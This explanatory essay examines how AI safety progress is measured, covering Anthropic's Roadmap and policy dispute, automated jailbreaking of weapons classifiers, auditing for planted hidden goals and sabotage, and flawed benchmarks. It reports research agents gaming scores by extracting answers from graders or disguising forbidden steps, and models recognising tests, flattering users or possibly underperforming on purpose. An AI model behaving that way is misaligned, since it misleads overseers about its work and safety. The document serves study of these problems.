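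The moonshot projects were more ambitious. One explores how Anthropic would work under extreme security, including networks cut off from the outside. In May the company moved the deadline by four and a half months so that staff could work on its broad list of security improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to see how much they would reduce productivity. It also planned to run models in isolated environments soon. Anthropic seems to have learned something about what was practical, which a target of listing components and estimating costs only partly measures. Physical security had been part of the design, but the team gave priority to other work. Anthropic has since added the physical security of data centres to its list of improvements due in July 2027.

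Provable inference guards against an attacker who secretly alters a model after training. The prototype checks that answers come from the right set of weights. While developing it, Anthropic began signing all its internal model traffic, which caught one rare, harmless fault. The project has gone a step beyond producing an output, because the company is already using part of the work.

Grades can depend heavily on who assigns them. Anthropic counts its policy goal as met, but someone else might have called its work a good start. It had promised proposals for managing AI risks globally, with requirements that become stricter as risk rises and eventually perhaps resemble the regulation of nuclear energy. The framework that it counts as meeting this goal (Anthropic, 2026) sets out what governments should do "in the near term", including requirements for testing, outside evaluation and disclosure.

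Five goals remained open on 24 November:

| Open goal | Target date | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators working inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 | Output |
| Build a system that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 | Output |
| Move towards "eyes on everything": central records of all critical AI development work, which AI searches for threats | 1 January 2027 | Outcome |
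| Publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | Output |
| Complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Outcome |

### The automated attacker

The red-teaming goal produced the clearest result. Anthropic had said it would judge success by whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those of its bug bounty participants.

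Anthropic's researchers built an automated system and compared it with bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September 2026. The comparison covered eight forbidden questions about biological weapons and three generations of classifiers. For each of the 24 combinations, they compared the system's result with the best human submission. The system did better in 23 and tied in one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

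This is a demanding comparison because the best submission is the strongest result from a large group of motivated people. But the 24 results are not independent, since the same system faced the same eight questions three times. The original goal also covered chemical weapons, while the comparison covered only biological ones. Anthropic did the judging itself and has so far published only a short account, with a longer one to follow.

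The scores also do not show how many different jailbreaks each side found. Suppose the system finds the best attack on a question, while human testers find five weaker ones that it misses. A defender would want to know about all six, so the bounty might still be worth running.

Finding jailbreaks faster doesn't reduce risk until someone fixes the weaknesses they exploit. The goal did not include fixing them, although Anthropic would have an obvious reason to do so. A goal closer to an outcome might require each new classifier to resist the automated attacker longer than the last one did. The most useful thing about the result may be that Anthropic can now run that test in a day or two.

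### The alignment goal

Claude's constitution is a public document describing the character and principles Anthropic wants its models to have. Under the alignment goal, Anthropic would keep the public version up to date, check a representative sample of training data and rewards for serious conflicts with it, and test how its models behave. The tests were to use interpretability to learn more than researchers could from behaviour alone. Anthropic also promised to "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that the models were safe, probably by trying its methods on model organisms.

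The results were mixed. Anthropic kept the document up to date and tested every model it assessed against that document. It tried its methods on model organisms, but less extensively than it had intended. The check on training data found nothing that existing reviews had not already caught, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A later run on another sample also found nothing.

The check may have found nothing because the training data was clean, or because the check was poor at finding problems. Here too, researchers could hide bad examples in the data and count how many the check catches. If it caught 95 of 100, finding nothing in the real data would be reassuring, but if it caught only ten, that result would mean very little. Anthropic's update doesn't give such a figure.

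Anthropic had high confidence in the parts of the behavioural testing that did not involve interpretability, and only moderate confidence in the parts that did. The shortfall it admitted was in red-teaming, which seems to be one of the high-confidence parts. Interpretability became a regular part of the assessments, although Anthropic did not report whether it had revealed anything that other tests missed. Because Anthropic set so few goals and rated its confidence only in words such as "moderate", nobody can tell whether that confidence is well calibrated.

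Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, eighteen days after the target date. It retained one commitment, to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. Compliance is easy to check, but it shows little about how models behave because the commitment is about publishing a document.

Anthropic could score the misuse goal because it had the bounty to compare with and because someone can identify a successful jailbreak by reading the model's answer and checking whether it contains the forbidden information. Alignment problems, however, can't be counted if nobody notices them.

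The wording made scoring harder than necessary. Most of the goal described procedures, and staff could follow them all without learning whether the models had become safer. One long-term aim in the archived text is better suited to scoring because it describes an outcome. Anthropic wanted serious violations of the constitution that Claude itself could detect to be rare in real use or to require explicit jailbreaks. The company could estimate the number of these violations per million conversations and set a limit and a date. That estimate would miss any violation Claude failed to recognise, but it would at least measure behaviour.

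### Are any of these goals about risk?

No goal on the Roadmap specifies how much less likely or less severe a catastrophe should become. The two open goals classed as outcomes come closest, because completing them would change how well Anthropic protects its models, but both will be hard to grade. Completing a "strong majority" of security improvements could leave out the one that matters most, and Anthropic itself says security depends on the weakest link. For the central records goal, nobody can tell from the records alone what is missing from them, and the contractor chats show how long such a gap can last.

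Anthropic's wider policy connects these goals to risk. For each of several dangerous capabilities, it sets out what Anthropic plans to do and what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do to keep risk low. One of these capabilities is automating or dramatically accelerating the work of top research teams, which Anthropic considers plausible as soon as early 2027. Its own plan for that level of capability consists largely of Roadmap goals, including the moonshots, the central records, better red-teaming and systematic tests of alignment. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding. Anthropic thinks developers should make a strong argument that no user, insider or thief could use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves.

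Anthropic does not claim that its plan would meet that recommendation. It writes that it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. The systematic tests remain part of the plan, but since October the Roadmap has had no dated goal for alignment.

### The dispute over version 3

Critics objected most strongly to Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, when it has a clear lead over its competitors or when all the competitors at that level can make strong arguments that their own models are safe. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that this leaves out the most likely case, in which Anthropic has a close competitor with weaker safeguards. He also objects that Anthropic decides whether its own argument for safety is strong enough, because he thinks a company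 can always persuade itself if the release is important enough to it.

Karnofsky replies that a voluntary pause was never a core aim of these policies. He expects that if Anthropic stopped alone without strong evidence of danger, competitors would take advantage and the public would think the company was raising a false alarm. He allows that a pause might be right in some future circumstances, but doesn't think anyone can specify them well enough in advance. Anthropic later added to the policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and described the change as mostly a clarification.

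Karnofsky also doubts that the threat of a pause made the old policy effective. He thinks people acted because they knew leadership had publicly backed a goal, and because missing it would embarrass the company and affect performance reviews. If so, the Roadmap could work about as well without the threat. But he calls this an open question, and the results so far can't settle it, because Anthropic might have built the automated attacker anyway to save months of work.

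Mowshowitz's other main complaint is that Anthropic can change its goals whenever it likes, so readers have to trust it. Karnofsky argues that rigid commitments are also dangerous, because they can bind a company to a goal that no longer makes sense, and staff who think a rule is unreasonable may follow its letter while ignoring its purpose. He adds that the policy is hard to change, noting that he began pushing for version 3 a year before it appeared.

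That last point applies less to the Roadmap, which Anthropic updated on six separate dates in its first eight months. Most of the changes were harmless, and one only corrected a typing error. The two that matter delayed the moonshot and ended the alignment goal. Anthropic explained both as choices about priorities or effectiveness, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a company has changed its mind about a goal or failed to reach it. It helps that Anthropic admitted the shortfall in red-teaming and kept the old wording online, where anyone can compare it with the results.

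Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic is "grading its own homework". The policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Since April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, has also been able to request one. Roughly once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether they worked. Karnofsky accepts that nothing in the policy forces the company to write a good Roadmap or Risk Report. He relies on committed employees and on outsiders who compare different companies' documents. He favours regular outside review, but calls it experimental because Anthropic has almost no experience with it. He also considers it high-stakes because reviewers would see highly sensitive information and could publicly judge how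 the company manages risk.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy, mainly because it dropped the commitment to pause, but became more positive after studying it. They think Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option because they think being honest about constraints is better than making a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also find the Roadmap more informative than the old references to an undefined ASL-4. Their main worry about other developers is that those companies will copy the weaker commitments without publishing anything like the Roadmap.

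They also suggest that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or spending for its Roadmap goals. The results since then support the idea. In both shortfalls that Anthropic has acknowledged, on physical security and on red-teaming its alignment arguments, the company did less work than it had planned. A staffing minimum wouldn't guarantee a good result, but it would make such shortfalls harder to overlook, and outsiders could check it without measuring risk.

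## Which parts of safety research have a usable measure of progress?

Anthropic could grade its red-teaming goal against a bounty, but it had nothing similar for its alignment goal. However, researchers have begun to build measures for some kinds of alignment research. Sam Marks (2025) argues for one in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*.

Marks, who works on auditing at Anthropic, says that in some areas of machine learning it is clear what counts as progress. People who design model architectures try to lower perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Engineers who make AI systems faster track throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time. Reinforcement learning researchers, who train models by rewarding success, try to raise the average reward. People could game any of these numbers, but Marks thinks this hardly matters in practice,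 because researchers agree that improving them is probably progress.

Alignment researchers mostly lack a numerical measure of progress, and Marks sees four main problems as a result. Newcomers don't know what to work on, so the field is hard to grow. Nobody can tell which lines of research are producing results and deserve more resources. Researchers defer to a few prominent people, who disagree with each other and may be wrong. And someone halfway through a project can't tell whether to continue, because the main feedback is how others react to the finished paper.

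### Finding planted flaws

Marks proposes a measure based on auditing games, in which one group plants a flaw in a model and others try to find it. Anthropic has run such a game. A human auditor can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start each game with no memory of the last, so researchers can run the same game many times with and without a new tool. The change in the agent's success rate shows how much the tool helps.

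Marks proposes that auditing researchers build tools that raise the success rate on a standard set of test models. At present, someone who studies how two versions of a model differ might apply their method to a few models and see whether the results look plausible. Marks would have them give the method to an auditing agent and check whether the agent more often discovers, for example, that training on insecure code has made a model misaligned in general.

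*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes Anthropic researchers' first agents. One agent held hundreds of parallel conversations with each test model and found seven of ten planted behaviours. Another investigated a model with a more elaborate hidden goal and succeeded in only 13% of attempts, according to a summary of the study. That model was Anthropic's only high-quality test of its kind, so the researchers used it both to improve their agent and to measure it. Marks estimates that building the model took one person eight to twelve months, though he thinks he could now make a similar one in a quarter of the time or less.

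*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger set, with 56 test models. The researchers chose 14 flaws, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each flaw in two ways, by training an open model on example conversations that showed it or on fictional documents that described it. They also used two methods of training the models not to confess.

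The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool. After each audit it made ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Raw text completion alone | About 35% |
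| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Several tools that had produced useful clues in separate tests did not help the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, sometimes it could not separate the clues from noise, and sometimes it had the evidence but did not reach the right hypothesis. Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity helped on some of the easier models, but the agent did best with tools that only changed how it prompted the model. A researcher who tested a tool only in their own demonstration might have missed these problems, which supports Marks's case for a shared test.

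The best tool's success rate varied widely with how the models had learned their flaw. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned it from documents. If the groups of models count equally, the overall rate of 58% implies a rate of only about 31% on models that had learned it from conversations. Nobody knows which group a model with a real flaw would resemble.

A commenter on Marks's post expects most auditing methods to score close to 0% or 100% on any given flaw, so he cares less about a tool that lifts the average from 50% to 60% than about one that makes a whole type of flaw easy to find. The Petri summaries, for example, lowered the overall success rate by almost five percentage points, but the agent noticed excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits with them, compared with 17 without them. A team that looked only at the average would drop a tool it should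 probably keep for finding that flaw.

Every AuditBench model also has a flaw, so the success rate does not measure how often an auditor would raise false alarms about healthy models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models in a smaller test of Anthropic's own procedure. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and did not flag either harmless model. But the test covered only five models, and the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment.

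Marks thinks AI control, a neighbouring field, is already closer to having a trusted numerical measure of progress. Control researchers assume that a model may be working against its developer and test whether the surrounding safeguards would stop it from doing harm. They can supply the attacks themselves and count how many succeed, as with attacks on the weapons classifiers. They don't have to work out the model's real goals, the step that makes alignment hard to score.

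### Proxy tasks for interpretability

Interpretability researchers have had numerical measures of progress for years, but they have learned little from some of them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a tool it gave lower priority in 2025. Sparse autoencoders represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features. The team measured how much accuracy this representation lost for a given number of features, and it found designs that lost less. A perfect representation would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and nobody knew what a smaller error meant for what the tool could do.

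The team learned more when it used the tool for a specific task, such as recognising harmful requests. It had expected detectors built on these features to work better on unfamiliar data, because the features were easier to interpret, but they mostly didn't. Attempts to use the features to remove knowledge from a model also went poorly. The features were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but the team didn't think this justified the effort the field was putting into them.

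In 2025 the team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim and reorganised its work around proxy tasks. Researchers on a focused project first choose a final goal that would help advanced AI go well. They look for a task on today's models that has an objective result and is relevant to that goal. Before starting, they ask whether success on the task would make them believe they had moved closer to the goal, and they look for another task if it wouldn't.

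The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Lindsey's interpretability team subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The final goal is a test that developers can trust, and the proxy task is to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. Despite the work that had gone into sparse autoencoders, they suppressed that awareness no better than a simpler method.

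Under this approach, researchers can still follow their curiosity for a limited time. The team tries to find out within about two weeks whether a direction is promising, and at the end of the exploration researchers must show that their insight helps with some task, even one they choose afterwards. Members of the team disagree about how much open-ended work to allow. Lindsey's group at Anthropic explores more freely and finds objective tasks useful mainly as a final check.

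A proxy task can also mislead. The Google DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model openly reasons that it should lie. The detector could do very well on a set of such cases and still miss a model that plans its deception more carefully. The results also don't provide a measure for the whole field, because each project picks its own task. Marks makes a similar complaint about methods that disturb a model's internal activity to see what it reveals. Their inventors each used a different test, so the methods are hard to compare.

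### Supervising a stronger model

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tried a method called sandwiching to study how people could supervise AI systems whose work they can't check. They picked questions on which a model knew more than ordinary people but less than experts. Ordinary people then tried to get good answers with help from the model but not from experts. The researchers used the experts' answers only to mark the results. People who consulted the model did better than either they or the model did alone, even though the model was unreliable. The method gets harder to use as models improve, because it needs questions on which human experts still know more than the model.

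OpenAI's Superalignment team replaced the people with a small AI model. Researchers train a strong model on answers from the weak one, then train a second copy of the strong model on the correct answers, which gives a ceiling. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

(trained − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak model scores 60, the strong model trained on its answers scores 72 and the ceiling is 80, the strong model has closed 12 points of a 20-point gap, or 0.6. A result of 0 means that the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 means that the weak model's mistakes didn't lower its score. The fraction doesn't show how large the gap was. With a ceiling of 62, a gain of 1.2 points would also give 0.6, and random variation could easily produce a gain that small.

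People have found this number hard to raise. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried several changes to the training method, and only one showed possible signs of helping consistently. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise it for a pair of small open models that judged which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days (800 hours combined), at a cost of about $18,000.

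The agents' best method also worked on other kinds of problem, though less well on some. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the experiment, reports scores of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. A second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' stronger ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they applied it badly, since they tried only one simple way of drawing out the model's preferences. They also think the agents' ideas tend to depend on peculiarities of the models and data they were developed on.

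The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics problems, one agent skipped the weak teacher after finding that the most common answer was usually right. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but their attempts to patch the system led to new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours.

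This measure is usable for comparing training methods in advance. It can't monitor the supervision of a superhuman model in use, because finding the ceiling requires correct answers, and a weak supervisor is only needed when those aren't available.

### Repairing known failures

Scoring a method by the share of a gap it closes also works for repairing faults in language models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that reduced specified faults such as flattery and political bias. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended this work to ten faults, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, seeking power and inventing facts.

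For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the published research, proposed ways to retrain a small open model, and shared their results. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on the test questions, and a separate AI monitor read their code before each run. A method failed if it clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

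For each fault, Chen and colleagues scored the method on three to five safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests. On each benchmark, they calculated what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is 43%. The geometric mean falls to zero if any benchmark doesn't improve at all. This makes it hard for an agent to get a high score by improving only on the easiest benchmark.

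The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Results improved in almost every case on Petri, which simulates longer conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, so the quality of the result depends heavily on the people who assemble the benchmarks.

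Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero after the check for damage to other abilities. Agents that started from a human idea did about as well as those that chose their own.

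The comparison favours the agents in two ways. The human researchers submitted one idea each, with at most two exceptions, and never saw a result, whereas the agents could see their scores and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the top scorer would appear about eight points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

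Anthropic reports that its agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while six human researchers closed 20%. This comparison needs particular care because the human figure is an average over the researchers' proposals. Anthropic puts the advantage of Claude's best method over the best human proposal at 20%, a far smaller lead.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it found about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's score on Petri, the same test used to measure the 65%, while Anthropic's full training had to serve many other purposes.

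A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. In others, it imitated a benchmark's format in its training data or disguised a forbidden step. None of the 39 became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

They also limit the conclusion to faults that somebody already knows how to test. An earlier version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". An agent has nothing to optimise if a fault is new or very rare. The researchers also did not check whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks.

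For alignment problems without a clear score, more automation could make matters worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), argues that even agents with no wish to deceive could produce a convincing but badly wrong case that a model is safe. If developers train or select agents for work that reviewers approve, the remaining mistakes will be those that reviewers are least likely to notice. Different agents may also make the same mistakes because their training is similar. Chen and colleagues chose benchmarks partly to avoid this reliance on human judgement, but the earlier agents managed to extract answers from a scoring system, so fixed tests need protection too.

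### Can a number guide a young science?

In the comments on Marks's post, Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, called "numbers-go-up science" an oxymoron. He argued that great scientific advances introduce new ways of describing the world, which nobody can score on the old scale. In his view, the alignment problem is serious partly because machine learning became a field where people improve numbers without explaining how their systems think. He thought that making alignment research more like the rest of the field would therefore steer researchers away from what it should contribute.

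Ngo also thinks that most of the problems Marks lists are normal for a science at this stage. New researchers should be unsure what to work on, because the subject is confusing, and learning to judge research is the main skill they need. A poor metric would be worse than none, because it would give them false confidence.

Marks agreed with that last point. He said he wanted critics to explain what was wrong with this metric, and was not asking people to invent metrics in general. He also thought Ngo's argument applied to any concrete problem set in advance, with or without a number attached. He considered solving a problem that nobody else can solve an excellent way to prove an insight. Physicists did this in 1945, when they produced a far bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

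That example supports a narrower claim than Marks needs. The bomb proved that the physicists understood the nucleus, but chemists discovered fission in 1938 while studying the effects of neutron bombardment on uranium, not while trying to get a bigger explosion per gram.

The history of astronomy is a better test of both views, because astronomers had an obvious metric for centuries, the error in the predicted positions of the planets. Copernicus put the sun at the centre in 1543 but kept circular motions, and his predictions were not much better overall than those of the old earth-centred system. Someone who judged theories by this error would have had little reason to change, as Ngo would expect. But in the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler rejected his own model of the orbit of Mars because it disagreed with the best observations by eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the apparent width of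 the moon. He then discovered that the orbit was an ellipse, and the tables he published in 1627 were far more accurate than earlier ones.

So the metric was a poor guide to whether the new idea deserved attention, though it was excellent for correcting the idea and eventually proving it. If auditing scores work similarly, they can help researchers choose between tools and check claims of a breakthrough, but a low score is weak evidence against a new theory of how models think. It also took astronomers more than 80 years to get from Copernicus to Kepler's tables. Another commenter defended Marks by arguing that alignment is ultimately engineering. The aim is to build AI with certain properties, and engineers have often built things with the properties they wanted before scientists could explain why they worked.

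Marks worries more specifically that his own proposal could lead researchers to develop methods that work only on planted flaws, if all the evidence comes from such flaws. AuditBench gives some support to this worry, because the best tool did much better on flaws planted using documents than on the same flaws planted using conversations. A flaw that arises by accident in ordinary training may differ from both. One commenter wrote that even if auditors found the planted problem every time, she would hesitate to conclude that a new model that passed their audit was aligned, because a capable system might exploit whatever they had overlooked.

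Marks suggests also testing auditors on released models whose faults are now known. An agent might examine the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering its users, or look for Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks. Nobody planted these faults, but they are known only because somebody noticed them, so an auditor could find them all and still miss faults that are harder to notice.

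## Do better scores mean safer systems?

A model can score better on a safety test without being any safer. One reason is that new models are usually more capable than old ones, and more capable models do better on most tests, including many that developers count as safety benchmarks. A developer who presents such a gain as progress in safety is "safetywashing", a term from Ren, Basart and colleagues' *Safetywashing* (2024).

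### Scores that rise with capability

Ren and colleagues collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the results on one scale. They used principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted combination of results on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between models, so they used it as a capability score. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other.

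| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts; used in research on supervising strong models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
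| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists them | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

QuALITY had the highest correlation with the capability score and the biology section of WMDP the lowest. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so the benchmarks in the top four rows behave much like ordinary capability tests. Ren and colleagues put around half of the safety benchmarks they studied in this group. The WMDP result is as expected, since models score well on it by lacking the knowledge it tests. The contrast between ETHICS and sycophancy is more informative. A model can learn what people consider wrong from the same texts that teach it everything else, but this knowledge doesn't make it act accordingly.

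Sometimes a safety score improves with a model's accuracy because of how the score is calculated. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. If one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated. But their average penalties are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the second model scores better only because it is right more often. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

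Safety improvements still count when they come from greater capability. If a model stops recommending dangerous doses because it has learned more medicine, patients benefit. Ren and colleagues accept that capability improves some safety properties, but they point out that it also makes a model more useful to someone building a weapon, so the total risk may rise. They also argue that safety researchers should work on problems that making models larger won't solve. Their argument is strongest as advice on where to spend money, and it doesn't negate the benefit to patients.

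The correlation also can't show why a particular model's score rose, because it compares many different models. A researcher who retrains one model and checks that its general knowledge stays the same, as Chen and colleagues did with their repairs, can use even a highly correlated benchmark. Ren and colleagues doubt that developers will stick to such rules. They cite Google DeepMind, which reported a version of a bias test as a safety metric although the test's creators had included that version only as a comparison. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, since one that produced random scores would also have a low correlation. With 26 models, chance alone produces a correlation stronger than about 39%, positive or negative, one time in twenty.

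Newer studies have found weaker links between general capability and safety, mostly because they test what models do rather than what they know. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measures capability with two knowledge tests. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, the more capable ones were somewhat more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and safety was −0.44, but it shrank to −0.16 when newer models were added, for a total of 40. For resistance to jailbreaks, the correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.34 after a similar expansion. Both changes could be due to chance.

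In the same researchers' first seven models, those that refused harmful tasks seemed worse at recognising harmless behaviour, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, so a developer who compares only a few models can easily find a pattern that isn't there.

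### Tests that miss what they name

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property in its name. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, gives an AI agent harmful multi-step tasks and scores how much of each task it completes. An agent that tries to do harm and fails therefore counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest of 18 models, ranked safest by this measure. It may have refused more often than the others, or it may have lacked the skill to finish the tasks.

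Another benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the fraction of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge, p is 0.527, so the program would score 0.69 and beat five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent and the program can't.

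Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, looked for such weaknesses in 210 safety benchmarks. They classified each by the risks it covers, how it quantifies them and how it relates its scores to the real world.

| Weakness | Benchmarks, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of data | 186 |
| Does not distinguish degrees of harm | 174 |
| Covers only known risks with preset triggers | 170 |
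| Relies mainly or only on pass or fail rates | 166 |
| Tests single exchanges, not longer conversations | 143 |
| Does not base its definitions on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 131 |

Only two of the 210 benchmarks were designed in a way that could reveal entirely unforeseen risks. Of the 36 that distinguished degrees of harm, 14 included a principled reason for their scale. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and treat the counts as rough. Some of the weaknesses are deliberate, since a fixed set of questions lets a developer compare this year's model with last year's. But a developer that passes dozens of these benchmarks may have tested the same few things repeatedly.

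Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations for test designers. To widen coverage, they should state what their test leaves out, search more openly for new failures, and include known weaknesses of machine learning, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data. To make scores reflect risk more closely, they should weight failures by how often the situation arises, use an established scale of severity, and report uncertainty. They should also define the harm they mean, record the exact versions of everything they use, check the test against real use, and revise it with help from the people it concerns.

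Weighting failure rates by how common each kind of request is can greatly change how they compare. In one set of results, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. In a large sample of real conversations, self-harm made up 0.05% of requests and sexual content 5.93%. Multiplying the share of requests not refused by these frequencies gives about one unrefused request about self-harm per 100,000 requests of all kinds, compared with about 900 for sexual content. (Yu and colleagues give about 120 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from their formula.) To estimate risk from these rates, someone would still have to judge how much worse one kind of failure is than the other.

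Weighting a score by use also changes what it measures. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark of how chatbots respond to teenagers with mental health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both responded inadequately 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is mostly because Yu and colleagues assumed that far more teenagers use ChatGPT than Claude. A health official would want the burden estimate, but it is weak evidence of which company has done better safety research.

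### Models that recognise the test

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The model might behave well because it is being watched, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It might also deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

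Models' recognition that they are being tested can grow quickly. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run. Anthropic reported a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese models going from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months. The levels are not comparable because they come from different tests. Anthropic's figures also exclude any recognition that the model did not put into words.

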